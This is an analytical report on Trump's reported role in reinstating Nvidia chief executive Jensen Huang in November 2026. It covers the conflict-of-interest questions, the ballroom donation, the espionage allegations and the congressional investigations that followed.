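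Whether Trump "profited" depends on the comparison. Kadoa calculates that if he still held the shares from his annual report, he was $0.5 million to $2.2 million worse off on 23 November than on 11 November, the day before Nvidia announced Huang's resignation. But a conflict of interest concerns what his own action did for him, so the fair comparison is with what the shares would have been worth if Huang had stayed away. By that measure he almost certainly gained. He probably gained on other investments too, because he has large holdings in Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies whose shares rose that day.

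### The ballroom donation

The ballroom donation came from Nvidia, not from Huang personally, so the AP's account by Cooper and Kinnard is mistaken when it refers to millions that "Huang contributed". Huang told reporters in October 2025 that the company had donated, but he did not name a sum. A year later the Washington Post obtained a confidential donor list showing $25 million from Nvidia, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump’s ballroom, Washington Post says* (2026). Huang discussed the gift under oath in an interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026. "We donated $25 million," he told a Senate hearing two days later, in testimony quoted in Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026). He said Nvidia's board had chosen the amount, the highest of the options it had received.

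It is less certain who asked for the donation. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, revealed after the House interview that the Trump administration had sought it, according to The Asian Age's *US Lawmaker* (2026). Meeks also said that Trump himself had asked, but the transcript does not support this. Huang testified that "someone from the White House contacted someone on my team". NBC News, relying on one unnamed source, identified the caller as Meredith O'Rourke, a Trump fundraiser who works outside government. Novaknown argues that the request still effectively came from the White House, because the White House's own pledge form listed O'Rourke as the main contact. That is reasonable, and a company waiting for a presidential decision would have cared little whether she worked for the government.

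Nvidia made its donation in October 2025, when its access to the Chinese market was undecided. On 31 October, Huang said that whether the company could sell its most advanced chips there was up to Trump. On 8 December, Trump approved sales of the H200, an older chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Huang testified that there was "no relationship" between the donation and the approval.

The sequence is suspicious but has other explanations. Trump and Xi had agreed a trade truce in between, which gave Washington a separate reason to relax the rules. Apple and others gave as much as Nvidia, although the gifts were large. The leaked list shows 67 donations totalling $333 million, an average of about $5 million. Nvidia also did not get access for its best chips, if that was what it was trying to buy.

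No one has produced evidence that the gift influenced Trump's decision to help Huang a year later. The gift matters because it makes Huang look like an insider, as does his access to the president. CNBC counted at least 15 times the two men had met or appeared together since Trump returned to office. "Whenever he calls I'm at his service," Huang told the House committees, according to *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026). He could not recall whether he had deleted text messages he exchanged with Trump.

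### Profit, motive and appearance

Trump's critics make three claims that need different evidence. One, that he gained from Huang's return, is almost certainly true unless his managers had sold his Nvidia shares after September.

It is much harder to show that Trump acted for personal gain. Asked on CNBC whether falling share prices had influenced him, he answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term." He follows share prices closely, and his answer did not mention his own holdings. "I'm doing it for the country," he said in the same interview. He had public reasons to act. The market had just had one of its worst weeks since 2008, and he feared that losing Huang would help China in the technology race. Those reasons would have been enough for him to act even if he had owned no Nvidia shares.

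Noah (2026), in *Did Trump Profit From Reinstating Jensen Huang?*, raised a more serious possibility, that Trump bought more shares while they were cheap and then pressed the board to reinstate Huang. This is speculation, which Noah supports by saying it "would not be out of character". Such a purchase would be far stronger evidence of motive than Trump's existing stake, but the published filings stop in September.

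The third claim, that the appearance alone does damage, needs no proof of motive. The evidence so far is the reaction of journalists and Trump's opponents. Warren and Garcia had complained about Trump's trades in August, to little effect outside Washington. After Huang's return, ABC, CBS, PBS and the AP all covered the Nvidia stake within two days, and Democrats called Trump's role corrupt. The intervention gave critics a simple example of an old accusation, with a famous beneficiary and a visible jump in the share price.

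Trump may have made the appearance worse himself. According to Osmonbekov, he told the Journal he had assured the board that his administration would not punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities law if it rehired Huang. She paraphrases him, so his exact words may have been narrower. But the assurance she describes goes well beyond the two about Huang personally, and makes Rogelberg's talk of a guarantee look less exaggerated. A promise to go easy on a company in which the president owns shares is very close to what people mean by an insider deal.

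The suspicion will also be hard to dispel quickly. Trump's November trades should become public by early January, about when Democrats take control of Congress. Noah's theory fails if the filings show no purchases during the slump, but Trump will have to explain any purchase they do show, even a routine one made by a computer model.

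## The intervention as a display of presidential power

Trump's Nvidia shares exposed him to the charge that he had acted in his own interest. Some critics would have objected even if he had owned none, because they think a president should not use his office to decide who runs a private company. Other commentators were struck that he still had the power to do this 20 days after his party lost both houses of Congress.

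### Getting his way as a lame duck

A lame duck is an officeholder whose influence people expect to fade because their term is ending or their party has lost power. Both apply to Trump. The day after the midterms, Cortellessa (2026) reported in *Welcome to Trump's Lame-Duck Era* that Trump's aides expected more staff turnover, more Supreme Court battles and a more isolated president.

Three weeks later, a Reuters analysis published in The Straits Times as *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026) described a president who still had plenty of power. It treated Huang's return as an early indication of what Trump could still do without Congress. Nvidia's board had ruled Huang out, but it took him back within three days of Trump's public appeal. Trump then talked to CNBC for nearly an hour and posted a doctored version of the photograph of him raising his fist after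 the 2024 attempt on his life. In it, Huang stands in Trump's place, holding a red bra. Thomas Alan Schwartz, a presidential historian at Vanderbilt University, told Reuters that getting Huang back was "clearly in the category of unorthodox".

Reuters was more cautious in its analysis than in its headline. It warned that Trump's actions "may yet boomerang" because Democrats have vowed to investigate and will have their widest majorities in decades. It also quoted Republicans who objected, including Senator John Cornyn of Texas.

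Reuters described only one kind of power. A president who has lost Congress cannot pass laws without the other party's help, and his own party's legislators have less reason to fear him. He still runs the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies. To get Huang back, Trump needed only the votes of a company's directors, who wanted things that those agencies could give them. But Trump can do little more to Cornyn, who lost his seat after Trump backed a rival in the Republican primary. An isolated president might well rely more on the powers he can use alone, so Cortellessa's aides and Reuters could both be right.

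Trump's power over his own officials also seems intact. Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt (2026) report in *Too big to fail*, an inside account for Axios, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for a new chief executive from outside Nvidia and a "dramatic shakeup". He softened his position on Sunday 22 November, two days after Trump publicly made the case for Huang's return. They add that Huang's opponents in the administration now risk a backlash from the president.

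CNN's coverage on 23 November stressed the risk to Trump and his personal role. Blake (2026) wrote in *Trump’s major risk on Jensen Huang* that Trump intervened when his political capital had reached a new low. On air, CNN's Alayna Treene said his remarks gave a "very clear look" at how personally he had involved himself, according to Raw Story's *'Big takeaways'* (2026). Another CNN analysis from late November set the intervention within a wider display of presidential power. Its text is not readily available, so it is unclear which other acts CNN had in mind and whether it saw them as strength, risk or both.

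### What a president can offer or threaten

Nvidia needs the government's permission for some of its most valuable sales. Under the export controls, the Commerce Department decides which chips may go to China, and Trump has made the biggest of those decisions himself. The New Republic noted that Huang has called sales to Chinese developers a $50 billion opportunity. No one has reported that Trump offered the board any new licences in November, but the directors knew they would need his goodwill again.

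Federal inquiries gave Trump a second source of influence. The Justice Department is looking into what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed's alleged smuggling. According to Rogelberg, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, is examining possible accounting irregularities and inadequate disclosures about chip sales in Asia. Reuters reported on the accounting part of that inquiry on 20 November, the day Trump told Huang to apologise and go back. In 2022 Nvidia paid the SEC $5.5 million for failing to disclose properly how cryptocurrency mining had raised its sales of gaming chips. That fine was tiny for a company of Nvidia's size, but a case about billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips could be much more serious, since the Commerce Department can also take away a violator's right to export.

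The government also controls information that the directors could not get elsewhere, such as what the intelligence agencies thought of Huang. This is partly why the two assurances about him were so valuable. It also explains why Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to know which officials provided the national security input.

Trump did not have to threaten anyone to make the directors consider what he might do. In July 2025 he told an AI summit in Washington that he had considered breaking up Nvidia before learning more about Huang and the company's market dominance (Nolan, 2025, *Trump says he wanted to break up Nvidia*). He cannot break up a company by decree, because the government would have to sue and win. But such a lawsuit can take years and frighten customers and investors whatever its outcome.

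Trump's public campaign also put pressure on the board. Once he had backed Huang's return, shareholders could blame the board if it refused and the shares kept falling.

None of this proves that Trump coerced the board. The directors had their own reasons to want Huang back, and no report describes a threat. But the way they decided suggests that they were dealing mainly with the government. *Nvidia's one-man board* (Basu, 2026) reports that the White House operation blindsided even Nvidia's top executives, and calls it one of the most extraordinary presidential interventions in corporate history.

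### The promise not to punish Nvidia

The most serious part of the story is Trump's reported promise that his administration would not punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities laws if the company rehired Huang. The two better-documented assurances concerned only Huang.

The claim comes from the Wall Street Journal, but how the Journal arrived at it is less clear. Osmonbekov, writing for Fortune, presents it alongside Trump's comments to the newspaper, as something Trump said himself. The Journal's editorial board made the same point on 23 November, but Raw Story's *Trump's 'political bailout' of ally unmasks the real reason* (2026) reports that the board "inferred" the assurance. An inference by the board is much weaker evidence than an admission by the president. Neither article quotes Trump's words, and he tends to describe the same promise differently from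 one interview to the next. He probably did tell the Journal something close to this, since Fortune attributes it to him directly. He may have promised leniency, or only told the directors that he did not expect any penalties.

If officials had examined the evidence and found no violation, Nvidia would not face punishment, whoever ran it. But a promise that depends on the board rehiring Huang implies that the company might be punished for choosing somebody else. Trump would then have been using law enforcement as a bargaining tool, even if nobody in the conversation thought of it as a threat.

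Trump also could not guarantee everything he is said to have promised. The SEC has traditionally made its enforcement decisions independently of the White House. California's attorney general, who does not answer to the president, is also investigating, and shareholders can sue. The Journal's editorial board argued that Huang had exposed Nvidia to such suits by misleading the public and the directors, and that the company's insurance of roughly $800 million to $950 million would not cover them.

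The promise would also lapse when Trump leaves office in January 2029. Federal prosecutors and regulators generally have five years to act, so his successor could still pursue a violation from 2025, although a pardon could rule out criminal charges. The promise probably gave the directors a reprieve of about two years, but it may remain a political problem for Trump for longer, because any official who now closes an inquiry into Nvidia, even for good reasons, will appear to be carrying out the president's bargain. The Journal's editorial board already insinuated this on the day of Huang's return, when it wrote that the SEC had opened an accounting probe, "or at least it had".

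### Earlier interventions in companies

Trump had been intervening in companies for more than a year by then. The Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, counts 49 government investments worth $30.8 billion since January 2025, according to Osmonbekov. In one, the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a small mining company, to increase output of rare earth magnets.

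Intel, a struggling chipmaker, is the closest precedent. In August 2025 Trump called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China, then changed his mind after meeting him. Later that month the government took a 10% stake in Intel by converting grants into shares, which made it the company's biggest shareholder. A president has no legal power to dismiss a private company's chief executive, and Tan did not resign. But the demand may have made Intel more willing to agree to the stake.

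Trump tried to remove Tan because of ties to China, then worked to restore Huang despite a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. The cases differ in many ways, and the suspicion about Huang's companion does not establish wrongdoing by Huang, but it is hard to find a rule that explains both decisions. Both executives did better once Trump was willing to listen to them, which suggests to other companies that a good relationship with the president may protect them better than a clean record.

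Trump gained power over US Steel when the Japanese company Nippon Steel sought to buy it for $14.9 billion. US law lets a president block a foreign purchase that threatens national security. In return for approval, the administration gained the right to name a board member and the final say on idling plants, cutting production and moving jobs overseas. These powers are unusually broad, but Nippon Steel agreed to them before the deal closed and could have abandoned the purchase.

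The revenue-share deals with Nvidia have a weaker legal footing. In 2025 the administration let the company sell its H20 chip to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December it allowed sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share. On those terms, the government would receive $12.5 billion if Nvidia realised all of Huang's $50 billion opportunity. According to The New Republic, legal experts saw the 25% arrangement as a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids. Osmonbekov's source for the 25% figure, a Reuters report, describes a tariff that Trump imposed in January 2026 on imports of some advanced chips. If the government collects its share when chips enter the United States on their way to China, it can argue that it is taxing an import, which is lawful. Nvidia has the clearest grounds to sue over the deals, but it wanted the sales.

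Barack Obama's administration also decided whether a chief executive would keep his job. In March 2009 it asked Rick Wagoner, the head of General Motors, to step down, and he did. General Motors was surviving on emergency loans from the fund Congress had created in 2008 to rescue the banks, and it was asking for more. The government was acting as a lender, and lenders often insist on new management before they put more money into a failing company.

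| Case | What the government sought | What it could give or withhold | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 2009 | Chief executive's departure | Emergency loans | Terms of loans under the 2008 rescue law |
| Intel, August 2025 | Chief executive's departure (not obtained) | Presidential goodwill | None |
| Intel, August 2025 | 10% stake | Grants for chipmaking | Agreement with the company |
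| US Steel, 2025 | Board member and vetoes | Approval of a foreign takeover | National security review of foreign investment |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 15%, later 25%, of certain sales to China | Permission to export | Export controls, with a disputed charge on top |
| Nvidia, November 2026 | Chief executive's return | Assurances about Huang and, reportedly, the company | No specific power; control of the agencies concerned |

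Nvidia in 2026 was not failing and had not asked for public money. In most of the other cases, the government traded money or a permit that the company had applied for. In November the administration offered assurances about what investigators and intelligence officers thought, and perhaps about what they would do next. Companies and governments routinely bargain over loans and licences, but criminal and securities investigations are supposed to depend on the evidence. Many people who accepted the earlier deals could therefore reasonably object to this one.

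### Conservative objections

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who usually want less government. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, published *The President Has No Business Picking Nvidia’s CEO* (DeHaven, 2026) within hours of the reinstatement. DeHaven objects to the intervention itself, so his objection would apply whatever Huang's merits and however good the president's reasons. He highlights a remark that investors "have grown accustomed" to Trump influencing companies' prospects in rare earth metals, energy and chips. If that is right, investors in such companies are now paying partly for the president's favour, and they have to guess whom he will help next.

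The Wall Street Journal's editorial board, which is conservative on economics, titled its editorial "Nvidia and Trump's State Capitalism". Under state capitalism, companies are privately owned but the government steers them through stakes, vetoes or pressure. According to Raw Story's summary, the editorial's attack was broader than DeHaven's. The board called Huang's return "a political bailout" with legal and national security harms. Trump had said a "very thorough investigation" cleared Huang, and the board mocked that investigation as the quickest in history. It concluded that Trump had put his political wishes ahead of national security and signalled that export controls were notional.

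The board's best point is about export controls, which work only if companies expect penalties for breaking them. Every other chip company can see how Nvidia fares. The board went too far when it compared Trump to Xi Jinping, who tells private companies what to do and can "ignore the law when it suits his purposes", as Raw Story quotes the board. Nvidia's directors could have refused and gone to court if Trump retaliated, and Congress and a state attorney general were free to investigate the affair.

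These critics can take few votes from Trump. He has long broken with free-market orthodoxy on trade, and his supporters have mostly gone along with it. The criticism could still hurt him by letting Republicans in Congress oppose him on respectable conservative grounds, without using the Democrats' arguments about billionaires.

### The administration's defence

The White House defends its dealings with companies as a way to protect the country's supplies of essential goods. Spokesperson Matthew Middleton told Fortune that the investments focus on "securing and reshoring America's critical supply chains". He added that Trump's work with public and private partners would strengthen the economy, protect national security and put more money in workers' pockets. This is a reasonable case for a stake in a magnet producer or an American chipmaker. Many Democrats have supported subsidies for domestic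 chip production, and taxpayers who fund a company may as well own part of it.

The defence is hard to apply to the choice of a chief executive, for which Trump offered a different argument. "We have to protect our geniuses," he said in the CNBC interview, adding that the country does not have enough of them. He suggested that keeping Huang's "brainpower" in the United States mattered more than any contact Huang might have had with China, according to Raw Story's account of CNN's coverage. Jeffrey Towson, an AI research analyst who taught at Peking University, told Osmonbekov that Huang was "almost a national asset".

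Huang's allies told Trump more bluntly that Huang was "too big to fail", Curi and colleagues report, a phrase usually used for banks whose collapse would bring down others. The argument had some force in November, since Huang's absence had coincided with a slump in AI shares, and the jump in Nvidia's shares on his return showed that investors thought he mattered. The Journal's editorial board replied that American success in AI did not depend on one man. It may be right about the long run, but Trump had to deal with a market that was falling that week. If one man's departure can endanger the economy, though, the government should want Nvidia to have a successor ready, and the search for one ended when Huang came back.

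Curi and colleagues report that Trump and Vance also had a policy reason for backing Huang. They saw him as a champion of open models, AI models that others can download and run themselves, and thought such models gave Americans more control at lower cost than the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. A president can legitimately prefer one executive to another for this reason, but it makes the intervention look more like a choice between competing companies' interests, which is what DeHaven and the Journal's editorial board object to.

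### Credit and blame

A show of power helps a president if it impresses people who might otherwise stop supporting him. Trump had a good story to tell his supporters on 23 November, because he had said what he wanted and got it, and the stock market soared. Spiering describes the result as "an extraordinary personal bailout" that cost taxpayers nothing, and says Trump wants credit for preventing another Great Depression. But the people most likely to admire this already supported him. Voters who had just deserted his party over the economy, corruption and favours for billionaires had less reason to be pleased that he still had the power to get a billionaire his job back.

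Opponents were alarmed, but most of them had voted against Trump's party three weeks earlier. Their alarm can hurt him only if it prompts people with power of their own to act, and there are signs that it did. At Huang's Senate hearing on 3 December, Spiering saw members of both parties eager to show that they could also control the technology industry. Democrats wanted to remind the companies that their future no longer depended on Trump alone, and Republicans wanted to prove that they were not beholden to Silicon Valley. If the intervention helped to provoke this, it may have weakened Trump's hold over the industry after displaying it.

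The greater danger is that Trump will have to answer for whatever Nvidia and Huang do next. Wright (2026) makes this argument in *Trump's Bet on Jensen Huang and Nvidia Carries Political Risks*, published in the conservative magazine National Review. He grants that the episode showed "raw political power", even from a lame duck, but doubts that it was wise, because Trump has tied himself irrevocably to Huang, to Nvidia's performance and to any later revelations about what Huang knew. Basu similarly writes that Trump has staked the US government's credibility on a chief executive who lied about his relationship with a suspected spy.

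Trump has claimed the credit, so he cannot easily leave the directors to take the blame if things go wrong. Taking responsibility for a company can also help a president. Obama did so with General Motors when many Americans disliked the rescue, and by 2012 Vice President Joe Biden was campaigning on the line that "Osama bin Laden is dead and General Motors is alive". If the company had collapsed, Republicans would have campaigned on its failure just as eagerly.

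Trump's position is harder than Obama's was. General Motors' recovery was enough to vindicate the Obama administration, but Nvidia could make record profits and still embarrass Trump if investigators found that Huang had told Alice Huang something he should not have, or that the company had known where its chips were going. With his political capital as low as Blake described, Trump has fewer allies willing to defend him if that happens.

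## National security and the investigations in Congress

The administration told Nvidia's board that Huang posed no threat to national security while several sets of investigators were still examining that question. Until then, anything they found would have embarrassed mainly Huang and his company. Trump could have said that he liked Huang and knew no more about the affair than anyone else. After 23 November, a damaging discovery would also suggest that the government had been wrong about Huang, had not checked properly, or had known the truth and vouched for him anyway.

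It would be by far the worst for Trump if he knew about the conduct behind the scandal and vouched for Huang anyway. What his advisers told him before the scandal broke therefore matters a great deal, and he and the New York Times disagree about it.

### What the administration vouched for

Nvidia announced that the administration had said Huang's return posed no national security risk, and Trump wrote that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by him. On 3 December, Huang confirmed to the Senate Banking Committee that Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the directors about his return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

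A person can be a security risk without breaking any law, for instance by leaving a laptop where a foreign agent can copy it. Evidence that clears Huang of a crime would therefore not show that he poses no security risk. Having "no evidence" also means little until investigators have finished looking.

On 23 November, the Justice Department's criminal inquiry into Megaspeed and the SEC's inquiry into Nvidia were still open, and House committees were due to interview Jensen Huang the following week. US officials had not yet determined whether Alice Huang spied for Beijing, according to i24NEWS's *Trump was briefed on Alice Huang’s reported links to Chinese intelligence* (2026). Orton reports that Trump wrote that day that Nvidia should continue its "thorough internal investigation" of its compliance with export controls. Trump may have meant to distinguish Jensen Huang from Nvidia, but Huang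 had run the company for the whole period in question.

A week later, on 30 November, the Justice Department went further than Trump had, telling Newsweek that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to *Jensen Huang’s Congressional Hearing Descends Into Chaos Before It Begins* (Cameron, 2026). Prosecutors seldom speak well of a company while still examining what it knew. If the Megaspeed inquiry later produces evidence against Nvidia, the department will have to explain that statement too.

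### What Trump had been told

The New York Times reported that Trump's advisers told him at least twice about intelligence linking Alice Huang to China's spy agency. According to *What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings* (Barber, 2026), a summary of the Times' reporting, the first briefing took place in late 2025, and Trump chose to take no action.

The second came around Trump's visit to China from 12 to 15 May 2026. *Trump briefed on Jensen Huang spy claim as Nvidia's $25M gift scrutinized* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio oversaw a classified memo about Alice Huang, which a small group of senior officials saw before the trip. *Trump’s denial about Chinese spy derailed by new Air Force One detail* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that a briefing took place on the presidential plane.

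Jensen Huang was not on the original list of executives for the Beijing trip. Trump invited him after the press noticed his absence, and Huang boarded Air Force One during a stop in Alaska. The first briefing came months before the invitation. According to Barber's summary, Trump took Huang to Beijing after the second briefing, but if Rubio spoke to Trump on 13 May, the date that accounts of Trump's share trades imply, Huang may already have been on the plane.

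Trump's answers about what he knew have varied. On 9 November a reporter asked whether he had known of the allegations during the May trip. "No, I didn't hear about it then," he said, adding that he had learned of them "not too long ago". Asked about an intelligence memo, he said "It could have been mentioned", but that it had not made much of an impact on him. By 23 November he had stopped answering. "You'll have to figure that out," he said, according to the headline of Raw Story's *Trump clams up on what he knew about Nvidia spy scandal* (2026), which reports that he repeatedly refused to tell PBS whether anyone had briefed him.

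The Times' sources are anonymous officials, and officials who warned a president have an interest in making that known. The reports give only a rough date for the first briefing and do not name who gave it. But Trump conceded on 9 November that somebody could have mentioned the intelligence, and two weeks later he would not answer. It seems more likely than not that somebody told him, and he may have paid little attention.

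Ignoring the first briefing may have been defensible. Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst who heads the Jamestown Foundation, told Mesa that intelligence leads take time to become something officials can act on, because "there's a different burden of proof". A president who dropped business leaders over every unconfirmed tip would do a lot of harm. This defence would help Trump more than the one he has given, but he can hardly use it while denying that he knew.

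Political Wire's *Trump’s Extraordinary Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes two passages from an analysis that The New York Times published on the evening of 23 November. The Times called everything about Trump's handling of the scandal "astonishing", including his denial, his "shoulder-shrugging nonchalance" and his decision to put the wealth of investors "over the warnings of his own intelligence agencies". The criticism of the denial is fair, but the rest assumes more than the evidence supports. The Times calls Alice Huang an "alleged" intelligence asset in the first passage and simply an asset in the second, although officials had not settled the matter. It is also not known whether the agencies warned against reinstating Jensen Huang. Trump says he checked with his intelligence chief first. The two reported warnings were about the relationship and came at least six months before the board's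 vote.

Trump also took sides early, relying at least partly on Huang's own word. On 9 November, Trump said Huang had told him he had no idea the woman was a spy, adding, "And I really believe him." In the same answer, he mentioned that the FBI was looking into the matter and predicted that Huang would "be in good shape". Barber reports that about a day later, two days before Nvidia announced the resignation, Trump telephoned Huang and urged him to fight for his job.

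### The inquiries

By early December at least seven bodies, with very different powers, were looking into Nvidia, Huang or Megaspeed. A congressional committee can compel testimony and publish it but cannot bring criminal charges. Prosecutors can, but they usually work in secret.

| Who is investigating | Subject | Main powers | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Foreign Affairs Committee and select committee on China | Security risks from the relationship; diversion of chips to China | Subpoenas, sworn testimony, publication | Interviewed Huang on 1 December; released the transcript on 4 December |
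| House Intelligence Committee | The classified side of the same questions | Subpoenas, access to classified material | Left the joint interview; had requested classified information |
| Senate Banking Committee | Chip smuggling and enforcement of export controls | Subpoenas, public hearings | Questioned Huang on 3 December; wants Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December |
| Justice Department | Whether Megaspeed illegally diverted chips, and what Nvidia knew | Grand juries, search warrants, criminal charges | Open, with no public finding against Megaspeed |
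| SEC | Possible accounting irregularities; disclosures about chip sales in Asia | Subpoenas, fines, civil suits | Open |
| Independent directors of Nvidia | The suspected intelligence effort against Huang | Company records and staff; no power over outsiders | Open |

California's attorney general is investigating as well. Trump's appointees run the Justice Department and the SEC. Nvidia's directors are also investigating, but they voted confidence in Huang before their own committee finished. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the select committee on China, said that the board's "brief internal investigation" did not erase the security questions, Cameron reports. Trump's opponents will not be satisfied if the Justice Department, the SEC or Nvidia's board clears Huang, although they would readily accept a finding against him.

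The Megaspeed inquiry probably poses the greatest legal danger to Nvidia. On 1 December the New York Times reported that Nvidia had repeatedly overlooked signs that its chips were ending up in China, according to Raw Story's *Scathing new report on Trump-backed tech CEO dubbed 'massive national security scandal'* (2026). Overlooking the signs would not by itself prove that Nvidia knew, but US export rules treat conscious disregard of the facts as knowledge, so prosecutors would want to find out why nobody followed them up.

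Senators also took up the SEC's subject at the 3 December hearing, where they accused Huang of misleading investors and lying to the public, according to *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (Wang, 2026). The senators made these accusations in front of cameras, whereas the SEC would need to show that investors had received materially false or incomplete information.

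Trump's own party moved to question Lutnick, whose department runs the export controls, without waiting for the Democrats. The Senate Banking Committee, still under a Republican chairman, authorised a subpoena for him in case he does not appear voluntarily. According to Mollman, Huang told the House committees that Lutnick and Trump were his two main contacts in the administration.

### Huang's closed interview

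Huang answered questions under oath behind closed doors on Tuesday 1 December. Three House committees had planned to take part, but the day before, Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, withdrew his committee. That left Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of Foreign Affairs, to question Huang with their committees' senior Democrats, Ro Khanna and Gregory Meeks.

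Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, objected that its regular briefings made its members "uniquely positioned" to ask how Nvidia's best chips had reached China. A spokesperson for the committee's Republicans replied that splitting the work between two committees would make better use of limited time, and that theirs would focus on questions that needed a classified setting. That division is reasonable, but it means the public may never see the part of the inquiry that bears most directly on the official assurance.

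Jensen Huang's interview with lawmakers lasted nearly twelve hours. He said he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy (Associated Press, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026). He said Nvidia had complied with all export control laws and had not knowingly diverted chips to China. He also denied giving the alleged spy sensitive information (Boggs and St. George, *Jensen Huang faces lawmakers, denies providing sensitive information to alleged spy*, 2026).

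According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang did not know or recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue the sales had brought in, what checks Nvidia had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it. By the chairmen's count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times, Bower (2026) reports in *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors*. That is about once every two pages of the 253-page transcript.

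The chairmen complained of Huang's "inability to recall basic facts" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Lawyers tell witnesses not to guess under oath, and the head of a company as large as Nvidia would not remember every customer's sales figures. But Megaspeed had been in the news for weeks, and Huang had known for some time that the committees would ask about it. Eight days before the interview, Nvidia's board had said it was satisfied with his candour.

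Some of what Huang did say in the interview is awkward for the administration. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Alice Huang had unmonitored access in China, at least once, to a smartphone and a PC of his that held sensitive business information. He was in "sporadic" communication with her from late 2023 until a few months before the interview. The New York Times reported, according to i24NEWS, that she was in contact with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 to autumn 2026. If both accounts are right, she was in touch with Huang and with Chinese intelligence during the same period.

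This does not prove that anybody copied anything from his devices, and Huang says he gave nothing away. But it raises the question of whether the officials who called his return safe knew about the devices. If they knew, they should be able to explain why they were not worried. If they learned about them only from the interview, they assured the board without asking Huang one of the first questions a security officer would ask.

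Huang also said he was unaware of any Chinese intelligence interest in his technology or of the FBI's public warnings about Chinese spying. He could not recall whether he held an active security clearance, or whether he had disclosed his affairs to the government while he held one. The committee's Republican majority, from the president's own party, compiled this account as a list of complaints, so it leaves out Huang's better answers.

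Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In the interview he no longer denied that smuggling happened, and two days later he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled".

### Executive privilege and a possible pardon

Executive privilege lets a president withhold certain communications from Congress and the courts if disclosing them would interfere with his duties. Mast told reporters the day before the interview that he expected Huang to invoke it. Cameron explains that the Justice Department holds that the privilege can cover a president's confidential conversations with private citizens about official business, but courts have rarely ruled on such cases. Only the president can assert the privilege, so Huang could not have claimed it on his own.

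On the morning of the interview, a White House official told CNN that the White House "did not direct Jensen to assert executive privilege" (Edwards, 2026, *Trump leaves Nvidia CEO twisting in legal jeopardy with sudden rug pull*). A Justice Department spokesperson added that the administration had not told Huang to avoid describing his talks with Trump or other officials. Edwards reads this as Trump abandoning Huang, which seems wrong. Nobody has reported that Huang asked for protection, and a claim of privilege would have made both men look as if they had something to hide.

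Three days later, it emerged that the White House had been more involved than its statement suggested. Political Wire's *White House Lawyers Provided ‘Guidance’ to Huang’s Team* (2026) quotes a Politico report that the transcript showed White House officials had exchanged emails and phone calls with Huang's lawyers before he testified. The News International's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang received White House guidance ahead of congressional testimony* (2026) reports that the lawyers handed over the emails after members of Congress asked about the "guidance" they had received.

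Lawyers can give a witness guidance without giving a direction, and White House lawyers normally care how a witness describes conversations with the president. But their contact with the witness beforehand was politically awkward for Trump, because his conduct was part of what the committees wanted to ask about.

Trump's remark that a pardon for Huang was "always an option" may do more damage. He made it on 24 November, the day after the reinstatement (Carter, 2026, *Trump plans meeting with el Sayed, says Huang pardon 'always an option'*). The day before, he had said there was no evidence of any unlawful conduct by Huang. An innocent man can accept a pardon to be rid of a hostile prosecutor, and Trump may simply have been declining to rule anything out. Even so, his critics can now ask the obvious question of why Huang would need a pardon if he has done nothing wrong.

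A pardon would cover only federal crimes, so California could keep investigating. Congress could too, and a pardon might even help it, because a witness who no longer risks federal prosecution has less ground to invoke the right against self-incrimination.

### What changes in January

Democrats have so far only been able to make requests. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons, for example, asked the administration to preserve its records on the suspected intelligence operation and on how Megaspeed obtained its chips. From January, Democratic committee chairs will decide which witnesses to call, whether to question them in public, and when to issue subpoenas. Most House chairs can issue subpoenas on their own authority, while Senate committees usually need a vote, which a majority can win.

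The senior Democrat on a committee normally becomes its chair when the party takes control. That would put Meeks, who wanted a public hearing, in charge of Foreign Affairs, and Himes in charge of the committee that Crawford withdrew. The House must re-establish the select committee on China in each new Congress, so Democrats will also decide whether to keep it.

On 10 November, before Nvidia's board took Huang back, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called for an investigation of the company's influence on national security decisions, including chip exports to China. After Huang's return, Schumer widened the target to Trump's officials, Nvidia's leaders, including Huang, and anyone else who had put profit before the country's security. "Democrats will wield their full power to investigate any wrongdoing," he said on 23 November, in a statement that Huamani and Madhani quote.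 Hakeem Jeffries, whom House Democrats have nominated for speaker, accused Republicans of "doing everything they can to bury this scandal", which would make it hard for him to drop the matter.

These are firm commitments to investigate but not yet a plan. Schumer did not promise specific subpoenas or hearings in his statement, and Democrats have many other things to investigate.

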